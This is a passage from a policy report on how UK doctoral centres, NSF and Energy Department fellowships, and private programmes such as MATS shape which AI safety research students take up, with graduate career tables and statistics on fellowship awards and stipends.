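The first students started the four-year course in autumn 2024, so nobody can check until about 2028, when the first theses are due, whether those theses kept to the theme. The centre's name has already become broader, changing from "Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems" in the bid to "Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems" now. The research themes still match the bid, so this may only be a simpler title, but a student who wanted to work on chatbots would also fit under it.

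### Where the graduates went

The next jobs of six people from the King's and Imperial centre give some idea of its retention.

| Student | Started | Next job or later career |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Henriksen | 2019 | Safe Intelligence, a company that grew out of Imperial, on making machine learning robust |
| Nandi Schoots | 2019 | Postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, on controlling models during training |
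| Francis Rhys Ward | 2020 | Research director of Arrow, a new AI safety non-profit |
| Mackenzie Jorgensen | 2020 | Alan Turing Institute, on human oversight and governance of AI |
| Avinash Kori | 2021 | Postdoctoral fellow at Imperial, on how AI represents objects and causes |
| Richard Willis | About 2021 | Postdoctoral researcher on cooperation between AI agents |

All six stayed in AI research, at least five of them working on safety or governance. Only Henriksen's job plainly continues the centre's theme. STAI CDT (2023) reports that he was the centre's first graduate.

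Public money also paid for some of the students' next jobs. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, funds the project Willis joined, according to STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025). One of the centre's supervisors leads the project. Ward also worked at the institute, and at York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, before moving to Arrow, according to *Francis Rhys Ward*, his mentor page on the site of MATS, a private safety fellowship.

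The six are a poor sample. Five of them are among the 12 people with known theses, so between 42% and 100% of those 12 stayed in AI research, depending on what the other seven did. The six are also easy to find because the centre or a safety organisation chose to write about them. A graduate who joined a bank would be less likely to appear in the centre's news.

The centre also probably attracted students who were already interested in AI safety. Ward started working on the risks of very advanced AI in 2019, a year before joining. Another student, Atri Vivek Sharma, wrote in STAI CDT's *Atri Vivek Sharma* that he chose the centre because his interests "naturally align" with its aims. Both might well have become safety researchers on some other grant. The centre may have done more for students who arrived with a general interest in AI, but these six careers do not show how many such students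 there were.

### Who chose the research

Ministers set the budget and described the aim in very broad terms. UKRI's 2023 call was a little more specific. It listed priority areas, and the Heriot-Watt team named "Responsible and Trustworthy AI" as the one its robotics centre would serve. That heading could still cover proofs about software, robot testing or the ethics of chatbots.

The professors made the important choice when they wrote their bids. At York, and at King's and Imperial, they responded to a general worry about unsafe AI by proposing the methods they already used. This is partly sensible, since supervisors need to know their subject. But it means a call for bids mostly attracts proposals for work that universities can already do, so it would be a slow way to start a kind of safety research that no strong department yet practises.

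Supervisors then had a second chance to steer research, because some advertised particular projects. STAI CDT's *Deceptive AI & Society*, for example, offered a place in a named laboratory to a student who would study when machines deceive people. Students who already had their own ideas seem to have had plenty of freedom. In STAI CDT's *Avinash Kori on his research, PhD highlights and what’s next* (2025), Kori said he valued the centre's flexibility, which let him pursue the research he cared about most. Ward said much the same of his supervisors. Both accounts come from the centre's own website, but the wide range of its publications supports them.

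The panel had the most power to change the direction of research, and it used that power only once in each round. When it chose York and apparently turned down King's and Imperial, it moved funding for new safety students from symbolic AI towards the assurance of machines in use. The panel may have judged the bids on quality rather than subject, but the effect on the field is the same.

UKRI could test how much these choices matter by comparing theses from the 12 winning groups with theses from the strongest of the 20 finalists that lost. The same kind of near-miss comparison would suit the American fellowships.

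## American public money for AI students, and private safety fellowships

The British panel could choose between kinds of safety research because several universities had bid to do safety work. The main American programmes support students in AI, or in science generally, and their funding calls list few safety problems. Private fellowships list many more, so their funders probably have more influence over safety topics than the federal government does.

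### The proposed second National Defense Education Act

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) urged Congress to pass a second National Defense Education Act. The commission had 15 members and was bipartisan, and Congress had set it up to advise on AI and national security, according to Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021). NSCAI's *The Talent Competition* (2021), part of its final report, asked NSF to create these places over five years:

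- 25,000 undergraduate scholarships
- 5,000 PhD fellowships
- 500 postdoctoral positions

The government would have paid for tuition, room and board, plus a stipend of $40,000 a year for undergraduates and $70,000 for graduate students. The commission put the total cost at $7.2 billion. It also wanted after-school and summer AI programmes, better training for science teachers, and a compulsory statistics course in middle school.

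The places would have been for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, to produce more people who could work on AI. The commission named no safety problem, and a student who wanted to prove that a program was safe would have qualified on the same terms as one who wanted to build faster AI chips. The commission included so many subjects because few American universities offered AI as an undergraduate major, so students had to reach it through related degrees.

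NSCAI defended the plan by pointing to the 1958 Act, which it described as focused on fields important to defence. It noted that the number of college students rose from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970. But a House committee had forecast that growth before the Act took effect, and the Act's graduate fellowships were open to every field. The first Act is therefore a poor guide to whether a second would have produced AI specialists.

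The commission also proposed green cards for foreign students who earned science doctorates at American universities and had a job offer in a related field. This would have helped people who can't get NSF's graduate fellowships, which go only to citizens, nationals and permanent residents.

Congress did not pass the second Act, but in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 it called for NSF to award at least 3,000 new graduate fellowships a year, according to *Fifty Years of Strategies for Equal Access to Graduate Fellowships* in Issues in Science and Technology. NSF awarded 2,555 in 2023 and has never reached 3,000. The law set a goal but did not provide the money, which Congress appropriates each year. For the 2026 financial year the administration requested $128 million for the fellowships, 76% less than the 2022 law authorised, according to Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks changes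 in research funding.

### What brings people to apply for NSF fellowships

In *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2009) used NSF's records of more than 200,000 applicants for its graduate fellowships between 1952 and 2004 to study the effects of changing the number of awards or the size of the stipend. They compared the stipend with the earnings of college graduates aged 21 to 25, and controlled for differences between fields and trends over time.

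When the stipend rose by 10%, applications rose by 8% to 10%, and the number of applicants with very high scores on the graduate entrance examination rose by about 12%. Offering 10% more awards in a field brought in about 3% more applicants the following year. A rise of one percentage point in graduate unemployment also increased applications by about 10%.

More awards also meant that NSF accepted people it would otherwise have rejected, but quality fell only slightly. With 10% more awards, the average fellow's mathematics score fell by about one point on a scale of 200 to 800.

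The stipend estimate depends on the assumption that NSF didn't set stipends in response to applicants' behaviour, which is doubtful for the largest increase. In 1999 a review committee thought the $15,000 stipend might explain a steady fall in applications, and advised NSF to raise the stipend. It was $30,000 by 2005. Applications might have partly recovered anyway, as they often do after an unusually low period. But they had also risen with the stipend in the 1980s, so the effect is probably real even if the estimate is a little high.

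It is also an effect on applications and not on the number of scientists, since many rejected applicants earn doctorates anyway.

The records are more informative about field direction. The table shows how the awards were spread.

| Field | Share of awards, 1952–56 | Share of awards, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 49% | 15% |
| Life sciences | 25% | 27% |
| Engineering | 13% | 30% |
| Mathematics, with computer science in 2004 | 9% | 11% |
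| Psychology and social sciences | 4% | 17% |

Most of this change came from shifts in the fields students applied in. NSF tried to accept about the same proportion of applicants in every field, so when more engineers applied, more engineers won. The main exception began in 1990, when NSF started favouring women in engineering, and later in computer science, to bring more women into those fields. As a side effect, applicants in those subjects had a better chance than others. NSF could therefore shift awards between fields, but for most of the programme's history it awarded them roughly in proportion to applications.

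### The awards of 2025

NSF had planned 2,300 fellowships for 2025 but awarded 1,000 in April and 500 in June. *Selection Bias for Fields of Study in NSF's 2025 GRFP Awards* concluded that each field's share of awards no longer followed its share of applications as it had in earlier years. None of the June awards went to the life sciences, although that field had the most applicants.

NeuroDojo's blog post *The 2025 NSF GRFP awards, now with double the bias* (2025) said that the life sciences had won nothing and that the awards leaned heavily towards computer science. The first claim is true only of the June awards. Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move* (2026) counted 214 fellows that year in research funded by NSF's biology directorate.

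If all 214 biology awards came from the April round, biology won about 21% of that round, the bottom of its 21% to 27% range over the past decade. At its usual share, biology would have won between 105 and 135 of the 500 awards in June, which is a rough measure of how many fellowships officials moved away from the field. That is a large change for a single competition, but small compared with the number of students who start doctorates in biology each year.

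For several years before 2025, NSF named priority research areas in its calls, and scientists objected to these priorities. According to *Selection Bias*, applications still determined most of the awards in those years. The priorities seem to have had little effect until officials began to use them to choose winners.

### What followed in 2026

The number of awards then rose to a record. NSF (2026) announced 2,500 fellowships, and Scientific American reported 2,599. The number of engineering fellows rose from 406 to 914, and their share of the total rose from 27% to 35%. Awards listed under quantum science rose by 39%, but to only 53. Awards under AI or machine learning grew more slowly than the programme as a whole, so their share fell.

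Engineering, rather than AI, therefore gained the most in 2026. Without the number of applications in each field, it is hard to tell whether NSF planned this. If engineers made up about 35% of applicants, NSF had simply gone back to following demand.

Award counts by label are also becoming a poor measure of research direction. In the 2027 call, NSF lists both artificial intelligence and quantum information science as subfields of all ten major fields, including psychology and the social sciences. A chemist who uses machine learning to predict reactions can apply under artificial intelligence or under chemical theory. If applicants think AI proposals win, more of them will choose that label, and the count will rise even if nobody changes their research.

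NSF also stopped accepting applications from second-year graduate students, without warning. When it last changed eligibility, in 2016, it gave seven months' notice. A student who becomes interested in AI safety during the first year of a doctorate now has little time to work that interest into an application.

Grant Witness examined at least 50 applications that NSF rejected in early 2026 without sending them to reviewers. Most were in the life sciences, and some were nearly identical to proposals that had earned an honorable mention the year before. NSF replies in its *Additional FAQ* that it returns hundreds of ineligible applications every year, and that several programme officers screened each application it rejected because of the proposed research. Both accounts can be true, since the total number of rejections could have stayed steady while more of them went to biologists. Fifty rejections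 among nearly 14,000 applicants had little direct effect on the mix of fields, but they may discourage other biologists from applying.

Zhang (2026), in *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*, reports that NSF expects to shrink the programme again, to 1,500 awards in 2027. That is half of what the 2022 law called for, though the final number depends on Congress. Gisèle Muller-Parker, a former officer of the programme, told Zhang that the estimate alone could discourage applicants. Freeman and colleagues' results imply that a fall from 2,500 awards to 1,500 would reduce the number of applicants by about 16% the year after.

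The White House has been inconsistent about the fellowships. It asked for deep cuts to them, then praised them in July 2026 as a bet on "people, not just projects" and said students should have more power to choose their universities and supervisors. A fellowship that favours the administration's research priorities gives students less of that freedom.

### Which safety problems the federal programmes name

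Although NSF's 2027 list has no subfield for AI safety, a student could do almost any kind of safety research under another heading. A student who wanted to prove properties of software would choose formal methods and verification, and one working on safe robots would choose robotics. A student of AI regulation might choose science and technology studies, or decision making and risk analysis. A project on whether language models deceive their testers would probably go under machine learning or natural language processing.

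The reviewers of that last project would come from the same subfield, so they might never have worked on safety. NSF allows safety research but doesn't ask for it, and the list of winners doesn't show how many fellows are doing it.

Federal scholarships in AI come closer to specifying a research problem. In April 2021 Senators Gary Peters and John Thune introduced a bill *To establish a Federal artificial intelligence scholarship-for-service program* (2021). It would have required scholarship recipients studying AI or a related subject to work for a federal, state, local or tribal government for as long as they had held the scholarship. FedScoop's *Senate bill looks to boost AI talent in government* quoted a supporter who said the government had to be ready to promote "ethical applications" of AI, a phrase with many possible meanings.

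In the 2022 law, Congress asked only for a report on whether such a programme was needed and feasible. NSF (2024) wrote the report with the Office of Personnel Management, and its discussion of AI work covered ethics, governance and law as well as technical skills. Two years later, NSF made a narrower change, turning its CyberCorps scholarships into CyberAICorps. In the new call, NSF names one safety problem, the "security and resilience" of AI systems. Security matters for safety because thieves who stole a powerful model could remove its safeguards.

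The Department of Energy has run a fellowship in computational science since 1991, funded jointly by its Office of Science and its nuclear weapons agency. It chose 30 new fellows for 2025–26. The disciplines it listed for them included machine learning, quantum computing, chemistry and astrophysics, but no safety subject.

NSF also funds National AI Research Institutes, groups of universities that work on themes such as farming, education or weather. Their students mostly work as research assistants, so the institute's theme and the student's supervisor influence the student's topic. One institute, led by the University of Maryland, studies trustworthy AI in law and society. Its theme is close to those of some of the British centres, but its students work on projects that their professors have already won funding for.

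Members of Congress have proposed more AI training since then. The U.S. House of Representatives' *NSF AI Education Act of 2025* (2025), which Representative Vince Fong introduced, would amend existing law on scholarships and fellowships in AI. The U.S. Senate's *NSF AI Education Act of 2026* (2026), from Senators Jerry Moran and Maria Cantwell, also concerns professional development and schools. Neither bill mentions safety in its title or statement of purpose.

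| Programme | New places | Closest it comes to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed second Act, 2021 | 5,000 scholarships and 1,000 PhD fellowships a year, on average | Nothing named |
| NSF graduate fellowships | 1,500 expected in 2027 | Formal methods and verification; cybersecurity |
| CyberAICorps | Set by each college; 14 won the first awards | Security and resilience of AI systems |
| Energy Department computational science fellowships | 30 in 2025–26 | Nothing named |

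### Private safety fellowships

Private programmes specify the problems that the federal ones leave out. MATS, a non-profit programme based in Berkeley, California, gives people a few months of research training with an experienced safety researcher. Participants have studied how models reason internally, how to supervise systems that are hard to check, how to test models for dangerous behaviour, and AI policy. Philanthropists provide much of the money, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been one of the main funders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its own fellowship, in which its researchers supervise outside participants on technical safety problems.

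Former participants often go on to AI companies, safety non-profits or government institutes, where they may supervise the next group. Public and private training overlap, as when Francis Rhys Ward, who held a publicly funded place at the King's and Imperial centre in Britain, later became a MATS mentor.

Private money steers research too, mainly through the choice of mentors. People apply to MATS to work with particular mentors, so whoever selects the mentors also selects most of the topics. In this respect, MATS resembles a research assistantship more than an NSF fellowship. A funder who thinks the main danger comes from very capable language models will support mentors who study them, leaving fewer places for newcomers who would rather work on the safety of medical devices.

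The length of the programmes probably matters too. A participant with a few months must pick a project that can produce a result in that time, such as testing an existing model for a particular behaviour. Developing a new mathematical method for proving that models are safe usually takes longer. The physics departments of the 1950s had a similar reason to favour thesis problems that a beginner could finish.

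A company that funds safety fellowships will tend to choose problems that its own staff find useful. These can be important, since the staff know the newest models best, but the company is less likely to pay an outsider to investigate whether it should have released its latest product. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest when it trained the people who would protect the public from its own plants. The remedy in both cases is a second funder with different interests, which for AI safety could be philanthropy or the government.

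It is harder to say how long this influence lasts. The NIH associates spent two years or more in Bethesda, and their research differed from that of the other finalists for decades. A programme of a few months is much shorter, but it can decide someone's first job in the field, and among the Boren scholars and the nuclear engineers the first job was strongly linked to later work.

### How much a public programme could change

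An NSF fellowship costs $159,000 over three years. Reserving 100 new fellowships a year for AI safety would cost $15.9 million for each year's intake, about 7% of what NSF would spend on the 1,500 awards it expects to make in 2027. The whole programme listed only 103 fellows under AI or machine learning in 2026, so 100 safety fellows would be a visible group. After three years there would be about 300 of them, only 1.5% of doctoral students in computer and information sciences, so the safety fellowships could matter a great deal to AI safety with little effect on computing as a whole.

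The programme's effect would depend on how many of its 100 fellows could have found private money for the same work. If 80 would have, the government would have added 20 researchers for $15.9 million, or $795,000 each. If it chose a subject that private funders neglect, and only 20 would have found money elsewhere, it would have added 80 researchers at about $199,000 each. These numbers are invented, but they show why a public programme that copies the private ones would be a poor use of money, even if every fellow did excellent safety research.

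A public programme would probably add most by funding slow work. Specialists in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues rated research into the inner workings of models as important but unlikely to progress much within two years. Doctoral students can spend several years on such a problem, which a short fellowship doesn't allow. Robot and vehicle safety and mathematical proofs about software are also candidates, because funders who worry mainly about the most advanced language models pay them less attention. Companies that build robots may fund some of the safety work themselves.

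Money would also affect who applied. NSF has raised the stipend from $30,000 in 2005 to $37,000, but prices have risen much faster. If NSF paid the $70,000 the commission proposed, Freeman and colleagues' estimates imply between 64% and 89% more applicants, though the estimates are not very reliable for such a large increase. AI companies could still offer a good machine-learning student several times as much. When the stipend reached $27,500, universities complained about the pay gap between NSF fellows and other graduate students. They would make the same complaint about a special rate for AI safety, which would also tempt students to describe ordinary machine-learning projects as safety research.

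Public and private funding may soon be harder to separate. In 2025 NSF's governing board announced a pilot scheme in which companies would help pay for extra graduate fellowships. Zhang reports that the board did not answer later questions about the scheme, and that President Trump dismissed all its members in April 2026. NSF has since announced a separate pilot to share the cost of four-year PhDs with universities and industry. Sharing the cost could fund more students than NSF can alone. But if AI companies took part and helped choose the projects, the students would be less independent of the companies whose models they might want to study.
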